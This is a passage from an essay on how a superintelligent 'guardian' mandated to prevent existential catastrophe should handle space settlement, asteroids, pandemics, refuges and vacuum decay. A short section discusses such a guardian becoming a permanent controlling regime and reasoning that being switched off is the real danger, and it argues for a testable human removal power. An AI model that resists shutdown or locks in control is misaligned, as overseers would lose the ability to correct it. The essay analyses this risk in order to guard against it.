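All those lives belong to people who don't exist. On a "person-affecting" view, we have duties only to people who are alive now or who will live whatever we do, so leaving Andromeda empty doesn't wrong the people who might have lived there. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone who died, but staying home might be no loss.

Bostrom replies that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as halting ageing, below 1 per cent, and those people could gain billions of years of life. If he is right, a guardian that takes the person-affecting view would still have reason to expand, and to do so quickly, because everyone it serves is growing old. In a 2002 paper, he notes that if "desirable" means desirable for people alive today, even a smooth transition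 to an advanced future 80 years from now would be a major existential risk unless their lives were extended.

The reply gives a guardian a stronger reason to leave Earth than to leave the Solar System. The Sun alone could supply 8 billion people with ample power. They would need other stars only if their lives kept getting better with resources far beyond that. Bostrom says it is by no means clear that the benefits of longer life and greater mental powers must tail off, but that is a weak reason to take a galaxy.

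There are also reasons to care about the future other than the people who might live in it. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who values humanity's future as a shared project of justice, knowledge and art. An existential catastrophe would cut that project short or drastically limit its scope. But people could pursue all three on one planet for a very long time, so Adams's view supports human survival much more strongly than space settlement.

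### Whether the lives would be good

Bostrom assumes that the lives in space would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think that most lives now are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could provide at least tolerable conditions. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres doubts that these lives would be worth living. He expects wars, and he also thinks that some of the species descended from colonists would wonder whether others were conscious. Those species may then feel no obligation to avoid harming the others.

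Torres has a point, because being able to provide good conditions isn't the same as providing them. How much this matters depends on how you weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a settled universe would be happy and a 10 per cent chance that it would be equally miserable. Settlement is a very good bet if suffering and happiness count equally, but a bad one if suffering counts more than nine times as heavily, and the size of the universe would then make the expected loss enormous. Greaves notes that views that give suffering extra weight are less likely to treat even human extinction as bad.

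A defender of expansion can answer that Bostrom's definition already excludes miserable futures, since it concerns the potential for *desirable* development. A galaxy full of torture would be a flawed realization of that potential, which the guardian would have to prevent. This is a fair reply, but the guardian then has to know which futures are desirable before it sends anything into space, and the answer would be hard to change afterwards. Because waiting loses so little, this is a strong reason to study the question for a few centuries first.

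### Who gets to decide

Whether to settle space looks like a choice for humanity to make, and a guardian that defines failing to settle space as an existential catastrophe has already made it for them. Bostrom gives this objection a good deal of support. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and points out that people could all agree on a wish and still choose a dismal future. Since we may be badly confused about what is valuable, he recommends keeping our options open and improving our ability to judge them. He adds in a note that, ideally, humanity would even acquire the means to end itself, in the unlikely event that it decided after long and careful deliberation that a quick end was better. If people may choose to end humanity, it would be odd to deny them the choice not to settle space.

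The expansionist's best answer is that a permanent decision to stay isn't humanity's decision either, because one generation would be making it for all later ones. That justifies protecting the ability to leave, but not leaving itself. People who stay can change their minds next year, having lost one part in five billion of the reachable universe, while people who have launched self-copying probes at nearly the speed of light can't call them back. A mandate could therefore define the catastrophe as losing the *ability* to settle space, and the guardian would have to preserve that ability without making anyone leave. It would still have to overrule a majority that tried to give up the ability permanently, which some people will find objectionable.

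### The guardian as the catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth through mass surveillance, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody starves. They date the existential catastrophe to the start of the regime, because that was the point of no return. A guardian with the survival mandate would stop the volcano and leave the regime alone. The guardian could also be the regime, since a mandate to prevent extinction doesn't forbid confining people forever.

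Bostrom lists something close to this among his catastrophes. In his 2002 paper, a small group that controls the first superintelligence uses it to impose its own values on the world. In his 2013 paper, he warns that monitoring the entire population to prevent disaster would, without adequate safeguards, create "its own very significant existential risks". People might not know that such a catastrophe had happened. In one of Greaves's examples, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictatorship's inner circle knows, and a resistance movement rationally goes on hoping forever. A guardian's off switch could also fail without anyone knowing until they tried it.

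The reply is that a guardian might save humanity's potential. Bostrom fears that without some global authority, rival factions could waste resources on wars or burn up whole galaxies in a race to claim them. A guardian that prevented this and otherwise left people alone would raise the expected value of the future, probably by a great deal.

Both sides describe real possibilities, so the answer depends on how likely each one is. If Ord is right that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of losing its potential this century, a guardian that removed all of that risk but had a 1 in 4 chance of permanently locking in rules that waste the future would do more harm than good.

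The potential mandate has an advantage over the survival mandate here, because it at least requires the guardian to consider whether it is itself a danger. But a guardian confident in its own judgement would conclude that the real danger was being switched off. People's power to remove the guardian therefore has to be a fixed rule that they can test, rather than something the guardian weighs against everything else.

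### Whose potential counts

Read literally, the survival mandate protects *Homo sapiens*. If settlers gradually changed into another species, as Torres expects, a guardian might insist on preserving a stock of unmodified humans, or forbid the changes. Greaves and Bostrom both think this misidentifies what is valuable. Bostrom says that permanently ruling out such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves adds that extinction is only catastrophic when it is premature, since the universe will eventually become unable to support any life. A guardian therefore could not prevent human extinction forever.

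Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Ord uses "humanity" to mean much the same thing. Both terms include whatever people turn into, and could include AIs. Bostrom would still count a universe run by machines without experiences as a catastrophe, because nobody would be there to enjoy it. Greaves allows an exception if those machines went on to create great numbers of happy beings.

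Neither reading gives any value to alien civilizations. If humanity died out, the survival of an alien civilization elsewhere wouldn't make the loss any smaller. A galaxy that aliens settled first would be missing from humanity's total, so a guardian would have a reason to get there before them even if they were harmless.

If the potential of all sentient beings counts, that reason mostly disappears. Suppose aliens would reach a galaxy a million years after us and live there just as happily. Bostrom assumes that stars last 5 billion years on average, so arriving first would add about one part in 5,000 to the galaxy's value. Destroying the aliens to get it would itself be a catastrophe.

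This wider reading could still require the guardian to go into space. Bostrom raises the possibility that we have responsibilities to suffering animals, including animals on other planets, and that a future in which we never helped them would be flawed. A guardian that accepted this would not object to aliens settling space, but it might have to search every reachable planet for suffering animals.

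## Asteroids, pandemics and the ageing Sun: how far from Earth protection must reach

Under any definition of existential catastrophe, a guardian has to keep humanity from dying out. For most of the hazards that could kill everybody, the equipment that would help belongs on Earth or fairly close to it. The table below covers six such hazards. The probabilities are Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for the next hundred years, except in the last row, where the outcome isn't a matter of chance.

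| Hazard | Chance this century | What would protect people | Where the equipment has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Telescopes, and spacecraft to change an object's path | 1.5 million km away for telescopes, perhaps as far as Neptune for comets |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Stored food, and food that needs little sunlight | On Earth |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Early detection, vaccines, isolation | On Earth |
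| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | The same, and control of dangerous biology | On Earth |
| Nearby stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Food and shelter, or a settlement out of range | On Earth, or about 60 light-years away |
| The brightening Sun | Certain, in about a billion years | A sunshade, or moving | 1.5 million km away, or Mars |

Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for any natural hazard, and protecting against them requires nothing beyond Earth. He gives the lowest odds to stellar explosions, which might require the longest journey to escape.

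### Asteroids and comets

An asteroid has to be very large to threaten everybody. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that one about 1.5 kilometres wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the chance of an impact that disrupts civilization at one in a few thousand per century. Most people might well survive such an impact. The best-known larger impact wiped out the dinosaurs and about three-quarters of all other species 66 million years ago. One such impact in 66 million years is a rate of 1 in 660,000 per century, which is close to Ord's estimate.

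Averages like these matter less once astronomers know where the asteroids are, because they can predict an asteroid's path. In 1994 they knew of about 100 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids at least a kilometre wide whose orbits cross Earth's. They have since found the great majority, and none of those is due to hit Earth in the next century.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how this works for a smaller object. A station in Chile discovered it in late 2024. It is about 60 metres across, according to WCBI's *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says*, which is large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. The News International's *Asteroid 2024 YR4* reports that the estimated chance of it hitting Earth in December 2032 reached 3.1 per cent early in 2025. More observations ruled out an Earth impact but left a 4.3 per cent chance of a collision with the Moon. By then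 the asteroid was too faint for any observatory except the James Webb Space Telescope, which orbits a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth.

The Webb telescope detected asteroid 2024 YR4 twice in February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact and put the expected miss at 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. It noted that the asteroid's path hadn't changed; astronomers had only learned more precisely where it was going. Before the new observations, the uncertainty in its position was 700 milliarcseconds, roughly the apparent width of a small coin five kilometres away. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives the miss as 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, which agrees with NASA's figure if that distance is measured from the Moon's centre. The same work rules out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

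Webb's role in tracking 2024 YR4 is an argument for putting some equipment in space. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit and colleagues, 2026) explains that small asteroids are far more common than large ones and soon move out of range of ground telescopes, so judging the danger can require observations from space. NASA is building a telescope for this, NEO (near-Earth object) Surveyor. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027, and it has five years to find at least two-thirds of the unknown near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres. It will look in infrared light, which shows dark asteroids as well as bright ones. According to the Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*, it will operate 1.5 million kilometres away, where it can see objects that the Sun's glare hides from us. Engineers in Colorado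 were inspecting its six-metre sunshade in July 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026).

Finding an asteroid helps prevent an impact only if somebody can move it. NASA tested a way to do so on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. The collision shortened the 11-hour-55-minute orbit by 33 minutes, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Simulations had predicted a much smaller change, and the European Space Agency (ESA) sent its Hera spacecraft partly to find out why.

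Hera reached the pair in November 2026. Lea (2026), in *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*, reports that the crater is as large as a sports stadium and spans the asteroid's entire width. Over about six months Hera will map the surface and measure the asteroid's mass, which should show how much momentum the collision transferred. It will also release two small satellites, one carrying a radar to study the interior. Stahl (2026), in *Hera's first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos*, expected the release about six weeks after the first pictures came out on 25 November. Until those results are in, engineers can only partly explain why the one successful deflection worked so well.

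A single impact like DART's would not be enough to protect Earth from an asteroid big enough to threaten human survival. DART changed the speed of the asteroid Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. An asteroid ten times as wide has about 1,000 times the mass, so the same collision would change its speed by 0.0027 millimetres a second. Over a century that would move it about 8.5 kilometres, or perhaps 25 if the small change in speed builds up from one orbit to the next. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. A guardian with a century's notice would therefore need something like 250 DARTs, much heavier spacecraft or nuclear explosives, which would be a large engineering project but a finite one, since the work would end once the asteroid had missed Earth.

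Comets are harder to guard against than asteroids. Sagan and Ostro estimated that active comets cross Earth's orbit only a few per cent as often as asteroids but make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, because they move faster and can release up to ten times as much energy on impact. Long-period comets come from far beyond the planets, and astronomers may see one only a few months before it arrives. Sagan and Ostro thought people might one day place detectors far from the Sun to get more warning.

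A comet falling almost straight towards the Sun takes about 10 months to get from Jupiter's orbit to Earth's, about two years from Saturn's, and about 12 from Neptune's. A guardian that wanted a decade to prepare would have to spot such comets when they were still nearly as far out as Neptune, using either an enormous telescope near Earth or smaller ones much further away. Of all the impact hazards, these comets give a guardian the best reason to work in the outer Solar System, but it would need only detectors and interceptors there and nothing at another star.

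### The deflection dilemma

Deudney's worry about asteroids goes back at least to Sagan and Ostro, who wrote their 1994 article largely to warn that a system for turning asteroids away from Earth could also turn one towards it. Later writers call this the deflection dilemma. Sagan and Ostro thought that aiming an asteroid at Earth would be harder than making one miss, though not vastly harder. They calculated that about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives would be enough to make one known asteroid hit Earth in 2070. A full survey would make misuse easier, because anyone seeking a suitable asteroid could search a catalogue of some 2,000 and might find one within a few years.

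Sagan and Ostro put the natural danger at one in a few thousand per century. They did not know the chance that a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician would misuse deflection technology, but thought it was probably much higher. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* gives another version of Sagan's reasoning, in which the odds of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period are about 1 in 10,000 and the odds of misuse are almost certainly larger. Sagan and Ostro concluded that people should do the survey now and build the means of deflection only after finding an asteroid on course for Earth. The warning would probably be decades or more, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting.

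Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, disputes the worry in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. There are fair reasons to doubt that anyone would choose such a weapon. It would take years to arrive, astronomers worldwide could watch it coming, and it might well kill the people who sent it. Anybody with the nuclear explosives needed would already have a faster weapon. These points apply to a government fighting a war, but a fanatic who wanted to kill everybody wouldn't care about the last two, and accidents don't depend on motives. Ord thinks a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one, because the natural risk is so small.

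A permanent deflection system that removed the whole natural risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per century would make humanity safer only if it were less likely than that to cause an impact of the same size itself. That means less than one such disaster in 100 million years, and no human system has operated long enough to demonstrate so low an accident rate.

Giving a guardian control of asteroid deflection might keep the system away from tyrants and fanatics, but the guardian itself could then throw asteroids at Earth, and people couldn't easily tell whether a ship was coming to rescue or attack them. A drafter could reduce this danger by giving the guardian standing permission to watch the sky, which threatens nobody, but requiring a separate vote before it moves any particular object. This follows Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, which does little harm when astronomers find an asteroid decades ahead.

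The arrangement would not work for a comet that gives only a few months' warning, because interceptors would have to be ready before anyone had seen it. Sagan and Ostro thought that protection against such comets was beyond the world's economic means and would bring even less acceptable risks. A superintelligence might make the protection affordable, but it would increase those risks. Governments could store the interceptors in parts, each held by a different country, so that the superintelligence could plan a launch but not carry one out alone. They might also decide that the risk from such comets is small enough to accept.

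### Diseases and volcanoes

Natural diseases have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions worldwide. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach every island and research station and leave too few immune people to rebuild the population. That is why Ord's estimate is so low, even with modern air travel. Governments already know how to respond, by testing early for new infections, making vaccines quickly and keeping some places isolated until it is safe. A guardian could do all of this better than governments do, without going into space.

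Humanity's long record of surviving natural pandemics is much less reassuring about engineered ones, because somebody may intend the harm. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes the general problem as keeping dangerous technologies out of the hands of dangerous actors. Companies can check their customers and the orders they receive for synthetic DNA, governments can license and inspect laboratories, and hospitals can stockpile protective equipment that works against any germ. Turchin adds that dangerous work can move to places with weaker controls. A guardian would therefore gain more from covering every country than from covering another planet, at least until another planet has laboratories of its own.

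A settlement on Mars would have some natural protection against disease because the trip takes six months or more with current rockets, long enough for most infections to become apparent before the ship lands. The long trip works well against accidental spread but offers little protection against an attacker who can send the disease on purpose or make it on Mars.

Volcanoes tie with natural pandemics as the largest natural risk in Ord's table, and they have the simplest remedy. A supervolcano throws so much material into the upper atmosphere that it dims the Sun for years, and harvests fail. Such eruptions may happen about once in 20,000 years, though estimates vary widely. At that rate our species has lived through about ten of them, including Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century would then mean that about one such eruption in 50 ends humanity's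 prospects, which is consistent with our having survived about ten.

The main danger is hunger, so the main protection is food. A person can live on about 220 kilograms of grain a year. Feeding 10 million people for ten years would take about 22 million tonnes, under 3 per cent of the cereals the world usually has in storage. That would prevent extinction if the grain was stored where people could defend it and had the seeds and tools to start again. Feeding all 8 billion people for one year would take nearly 1.8 billion tonnes, about twice what is in storage. A guardian with the survival mandate could fulfil it with the smaller amount and let nearly everybody starve. People would presumably want a mandate that covered the larger amount, which would require crops that grow in dim light and food made in factories. These foods would work equally well after a large asteroid impact, because darkness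 and cold would also cause many of the deaths.

### Exploding stars and the Sun

A star that exploded close to us would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and the damage might last for years. An ordinary supernova is dangerous within about 30 light-years. No star within that range looks likely to explode soon, and Betelgeuse, the best-known candidate, is several hundred light-years away. A gamma-ray burst, a narrow beam from a rarer kind of explosion, could do harm from thousands of light-years away, but only if it pointed at us.

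Edge's *The Longevity Factor*, an essay on how long civilizations last, argues that Mars can only be a stepping stone because one supernova could strike two neighbouring planets together. It suggests that the first target might be Proxima b, which orbits the nearest star to the Sun. Settling there would give little protection against supernovae. If each one is dangerous within 30 light-years, about 90 per cent of those that could harm Earth would also harm Proxima b. Two settlements would have to be more than 60 light-years apart for no single explosion to endanger both, and a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 600 years to cover that distance.

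Stellar explosions pose a risk of 1 in 1,000,000,000 per century, which would add up to about 1 per cent over a billion years. Stored food and shelter from ultraviolet light would save many people if one happened, so this risk alone gives a guardian a weak reason to go to the stars and no reason to hurry.

Unlike the other threats, the Sun's brightening is sure to happen. The Sun gets about 10 per cent brighter every billion years, and in roughly a billion years Earth will probably be too hot to keep its oceans. A guardian on a 200-year term can ignore this, since the Sun will brighten by about two-millionths of one per cent in that time. A guardian with no end date would eventually have to act, but it has several remedies that don't require going to another star. It could put a sunshade between Earth and the Sun, at the same distance from Earth as NEO Surveyor. To cancel a 10 per cent increase,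 the shade would have to block about an eleventh of the sunlight that falls on Earth, which takes at least 12 million square kilometres of material, more than the area of Canada. The guardian could also move Earth about 7 million kilometres further out by steering large asteroids past it many thousands of times, though the deflection dilemma would then be permanent. Or people could move to Mars, which gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth.

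The Sun will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years, and people will then need either another star or an artificial source of energy. A duty to protect them with no end date would therefore eventually extend beyond the Solar System. But a guardian that waited a million years before starting on the sunshade would use only 0.1 per cent of the time available to build it.

### How many settlements survival needs

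The usual reason to settle other planets is that remedies can fail. Edge's essay quotes Stephen Hawking, who thought that a disaster to Earth becomes "a near certainty in the next thousand or ten thousand years". A 95 per cent chance of disaster within 10,000 years requires a risk of about 3 per cent per century, and the same chance within 1,000 years requires about 26 per cent. Natural hazards can't be that dangerous, or our species wouldn't have lasted 2,000 centuries. Hawking's estimate must therefore rest almost entirely on dangers that people create, and distance may help much less against those.

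Suppose, though, that distance does protect against the hazards. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many copies of something you need for it to last for ever if each copy has a fixed chance of being destroyed. Their reasoning applies to settlements if each one perishes independently and the survivors replace those lost. Let p be the chance that a settlement perishes in a given century, and N the number of settlements.

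1. The chance that all N perish in the same century is p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N.
2. Humanity gets through a century with probability 1 − p^N. Its chance of surviving for ever is the product of these probabilities over all future centuries.
3. If N never changes, every factor in the product is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero. So any fixed number of settlements fails in the end.
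4. The product can stay above zero if p^N, added up over all centuries, comes to a finite total. In that case there is some century after which the remaining terms add up to less than one half. The chance that any of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so from then on humanity has better than even odds of surviving for ever. It also has some chance of getting through the limited number of centuries before that.
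5. So p^N has to shrink fast enough as time passes. If it shrinks like 1/t, where t counts the centuries, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. If it shrinks like 1/t^a, with a greater than 1, the total is finite.
6. Setting p^N equal to 1/t^a and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1/p) = a × ln t, so N = a × ln t / ln(1/p).

The number of settlements therefore has to grow only extremely slowly, with the logarithm of time. If p is 1 in 10,000 per century, a is 1.1, and N is rounded up to a whole number, the formula gives one settlement for the first 430,000 years, two until about 1.9 billion years from now, and three until about 8 trillion. On that schedule humanity has about a 47 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Always keeping one more settlement than the formula requires raises the chance to about 99.99 per cent.

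A billion years is long enough for most purposes, and over that period a fixed number does very well. At the same p, a billion years contains 10 million centuries in which all the settlements might perish together:

| Settlements | Chance per century of losing all of them | Chance of losing all of them within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | About 10 per cent |
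| 3 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | About 1 in a billion |

The second settlement turns near-certain extinction into a 10 per cent chance of it, and the third nearly removes what is left. The fourth removes a risk of 1 in 100,000 spread over a billion years. A guardian that considered only extinction risk would still build it, and then a fifth, but one that gave any weight to the resources used would have trouble justifying either. The argument for expanding to protect against independent hazards is therefore strong at first but becomes weak long before a galaxy is settled.

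These numbers depend on p, though less than you might expect. A new settlement on Mars would surely be more fragile than Earth. If every settlement had a 1 in 100 chance of perishing each century, it would take six settlements instead of three to reduce the risk over a billion years to 1 in 100,000.

The speed of replacement matters more, and Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying is much faster than destruction. Suppose there were two settlements and a lost one took 1,000 years to rebuild. The chance that one perishes in a given century is 2 in 10,000, and the chance that the other perishes during the rebuilding is 10 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives a 2 in 10 million chance per century of a disaster that leads to total loss. Over a billion years, the chance of total loss would be about 86 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent that fast copying gives. A third settlement would bring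 it down to about 0.3 per cent, so slow rebuilding is a reason to add one more settlement rather than thousands.

Under the formula, a settlement also counts as a copy only if it could rebuild the others. A base on Mars that imports its computer chips and medicines from Earth would die a few years after Earth did, so there would still be only one settlement. Building a second Earth-sized industry is a much bigger undertaking than landing a few thousand people, and a settlement that was only partly self-sufficient would not count.

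### Where copies stop helping

Real settlements partly depend on each other even when they can feed themselves. They may use the same software, trade with each other, or orbit the same star. Sandberg and Armstrong show that moderate dependence weakens protection only a little. In one of their examples, a fraction of the settlements always share the same fate, so together they protect no better than one, while the rest are independent. If half are tied together, four settlements protect as well as three independent ones. If nine-tenths are tied together, it takes 20. Even if people had to square the number of settlements to make up for the dependence, the required number would still grow very slowly.

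A risk that all settlements share is much worse, because adding settlements doesn't reduce it. Suppose that, besides the local hazards, there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once. With one settlement the total risk is 101 in a million per century, and with two it is 1.01 in a million. A third brings it down to 1.000001 in a million, and further settlements make almost no difference. At that rate we would expect about ten such disasters in a billion years, so humanity would almost certainly not last that long, whether it had three settlements or 3 billion. If the settlements can cause the disaster themselves, each new one makes it more likely.

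Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks shared by all the copies to dominate in practice, so that beyond a certain point making more copies stops helping. Some of these risks come from the backup system itself. For instance, the machinery that detects and replaces dead copies could fail everywhere in the same way. To guard against that, they would use several independent systems to manage the copies, and slowly increase the number of systems too. Other shared risks come from outside. They mention that matter may eventually become unable to store information, which would destroy every backup. For a guardian, the nearer examples are vacuum decay and a hostile AI that can travel wherever people can.

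The same paper describes a way to survive for ever without settlements. A single copy has some chance of lasting indefinitely if the risk on Earth falls fast enough for the total risk over time to stay finite. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 6 this century, which is Ord's figure, and a guardian halved it every century after that, humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving for ever on one planet. Nobody could keep halving a risk indefinitely, least of all one that comes from the Sun. But the example weakens the argument that a guardian must expand because the chance of failure never reaches zero, since that chance only has to keep falling quickly enough and work on Earth can reduce it.

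### Refuges on Earth

People can also get some of the benefit of a second settlement without leaving Earth. Turchin divides protection into a Plan A, which prevents a catastrophe, and a Plan B, which lets some people survive one. Settling space belongs to Plan B, together with refuges and stockpiles on Earth. He thinks people should prepare both plans at once, but that preventing a catastrophe is simpler and more likely to work than surviving it.

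A settlement on Mars would keep some humans alive if a comet hit Earth, but it wouldn't save anyone on Earth. A guardian with the survival mandate might regard the comet as dealt with once the settlement could support itself, but the 8 billion people on Earth would still need a telescope to find the comet and an interceptor to stop it.

Turchin mentions remote islands and nuclear submarines as refuges. He and a colleague identified eight stages at which people could develop submarines as refuges, with costs from one million to 100 billion dollars and preparation times from 5 to 30 years. He favours simple versions because they cost less, start earlier and are more likely to happen, though new technology can make them obsolete.

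A refuge is less independent than another planet, but even an unreliable one can make a large difference. If a disaster that would kill everybody outside the refuges has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each century, and a single refuge fails one time in ten, the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000. With three refuges of different kinds that fail independently, it is 1 in 10 million. A second planet as safe as Earth would reduce it to 1 in 100 million, but would probably take centuries to build, while submarines that could serve as refuges already exist. The refuges' independence is also doubtful, because a ten-year winter would exhaust the food in all three at about the same time.

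Refuges would also help with dangers that a closed list misses. Turchin recommends general measures partly because they may work against risks that nobody has thought of. A bunker with ten years of food would feed its occupants whatever caused the harvest to fail. A drafter could therefore keep the guardian's list short and have governments run the refuges themselves.

Some dangers would defeat any refuge on Earth. The Sun will eventually heat the whole planet, and a hostile AI could look for survivors underground. A settlement elsewhere would escape the heat, but it would escape the AI only if the AI couldn't follow it or chose not to.

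## Vacuum decay: what a guardian could and could not prevent

Vacuum decay would destroy a bunker on Earth, a settlement on Mars and a colony at the nearest star within a few years of each other. Physicists don't know whether it can happen. If it can, no shield or interceptor would help, and a guardian's only option would be to stop it from starting.

### How empty space could decay

Fields fill all of space, particles are disturbances in those fields, and the vacuum is what remains when there are no particles. One of these fields, the Higgs field, has a value above zero even in empty space, which gives other particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back if you push it uphill. Since the 1970s physicists have wondered whether a lower valley lies further out. If it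 does, we live in a "false vacuum". This vacuum is metastable: it survives small disturbances but won't last forever, because quantum mechanics occasionally lets a patch of space tunnel through the hill between the valleys.

The patch has to be big enough to survive. The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* compares it to a bubble in a fizzy drink, which needs energy to form its surface and gains energy from its volume. In the simplest version, the wall of a bubble of radius R takes 4πR²σ of energy to form, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area. The bubble's volume releases (4/3)πR³ε, where ε is the energy difference between the two vacuums per unit volume. The net energy needed rises until R reaches 2σ/ε and then falls, so smaller bubbles shrink away and larger ones grow. A bubble that forms by itself in empty space has no outside source of energy, so it has to appear at radius 3σ/ε,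 where the energy released equals the energy of the wall. Such a large fluctuation can be extraordinarily rare.

As the bubble grows, the released energy pushes its wall to nearly the speed of light. Light from the bubble's birth stays ahead of the wall by only about the bubble's original radius, so if that radius was smaller than an atom, the warning would last less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia showed in 1980 that the interior would probably also collapse under its own gravity, which would keep any new form of life from arising there.

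### Whether our vacuum is a false one

The best evidence on whether a lower-energy vacuum exists comes from the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers the energy of the Higgs field at very high field strengths. If it is heavy enough, the energy there drops below that of our vacuum.

Measurements of the top quark's mass are too close to the limit for complete stability to show whether the vacuum is stable. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, put that limit at 171.53 GeV, give or take 0.42 (a proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV). Two of the mass values they review, 172.1 and 170.5, are within about one standard deviation of the limit, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the error. A third, 172.81, is 2.6 standard deviations above it. They conclude that the answer depends on which measurement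 is used. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, found that stability is between 0.7 and 5.1 standard deviations away, depending on how physicists define and extract the mass. They estimate that reducing the uncertainties in the top mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force to between a half and a third of their present size would settle whether the vacuum is completely stable.

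It would settle the question only if the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, holds at energies at least a million times higher than any collider has reached. Undiscovered particles could stabilize or destabilize the vacuum.

If the vacuum is metastable and the Standard Model holds, there is still no hurry. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) gives a lifetime of about 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) reports a correction that might make decay happen 10,000 times sooner. The corrected calculation in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) raises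 the decay rate about a millionfold, to 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec (a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on a side). At that rate, the chance that a bubble forms anywhere in the observable universe in the next ten billion years is roughly 1 in 10⁸⁶⁵.

### What cosmic rays rule out

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders to vacuum decay. When the most energetic cosmic ray ever detected strikes a proton at rest, the collision has about 50 times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in use. This is good evidence that the next few generations of colliders are safe.

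Our survival alone doesn't show that vacuum decay is rare, because nobody would be here to notice if the universe around us had decayed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by using the fact that Earth formed rather late. If disasters of this kind were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. From this they derived their limit of one natural disaster in a billion years. The limit doesn't depend on what causes the disaster, so it also covers bubbles that somebody else started.

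But cosmic rays mostly collide in pairs. *Destroying the universe* points out that three-way collisions at the highest energies are very rare and that collisions of many cosmic rays have never happened, so the record provides almost no evidence about carefully designed collisions and little about what a civilization with a galaxy's resources could do.

### Could anyone set it off?

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed physicists for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. They identified 105 researchers with relevant expertise and received 20 anonymous replies from 17 institutions. Of the respondents, 85 per cent had published on vacuum decay.

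The 20 respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent on average, but most of their answers were far from that figure. Seven answered between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven answered 10 per cent or less, many because they expect the Standard Model to fail at the relevant energies. Six chose 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

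The survey then asked how likely it is, if the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay, on purpose or by accident. Most respondents (eleven) said 0 per cent, and five said 90 per cent or more. The reported average of 18.8 per cent can't be right, since the answers described in the paper average at least 25 per cent. The split between the two groups is more informative than the average anyway.

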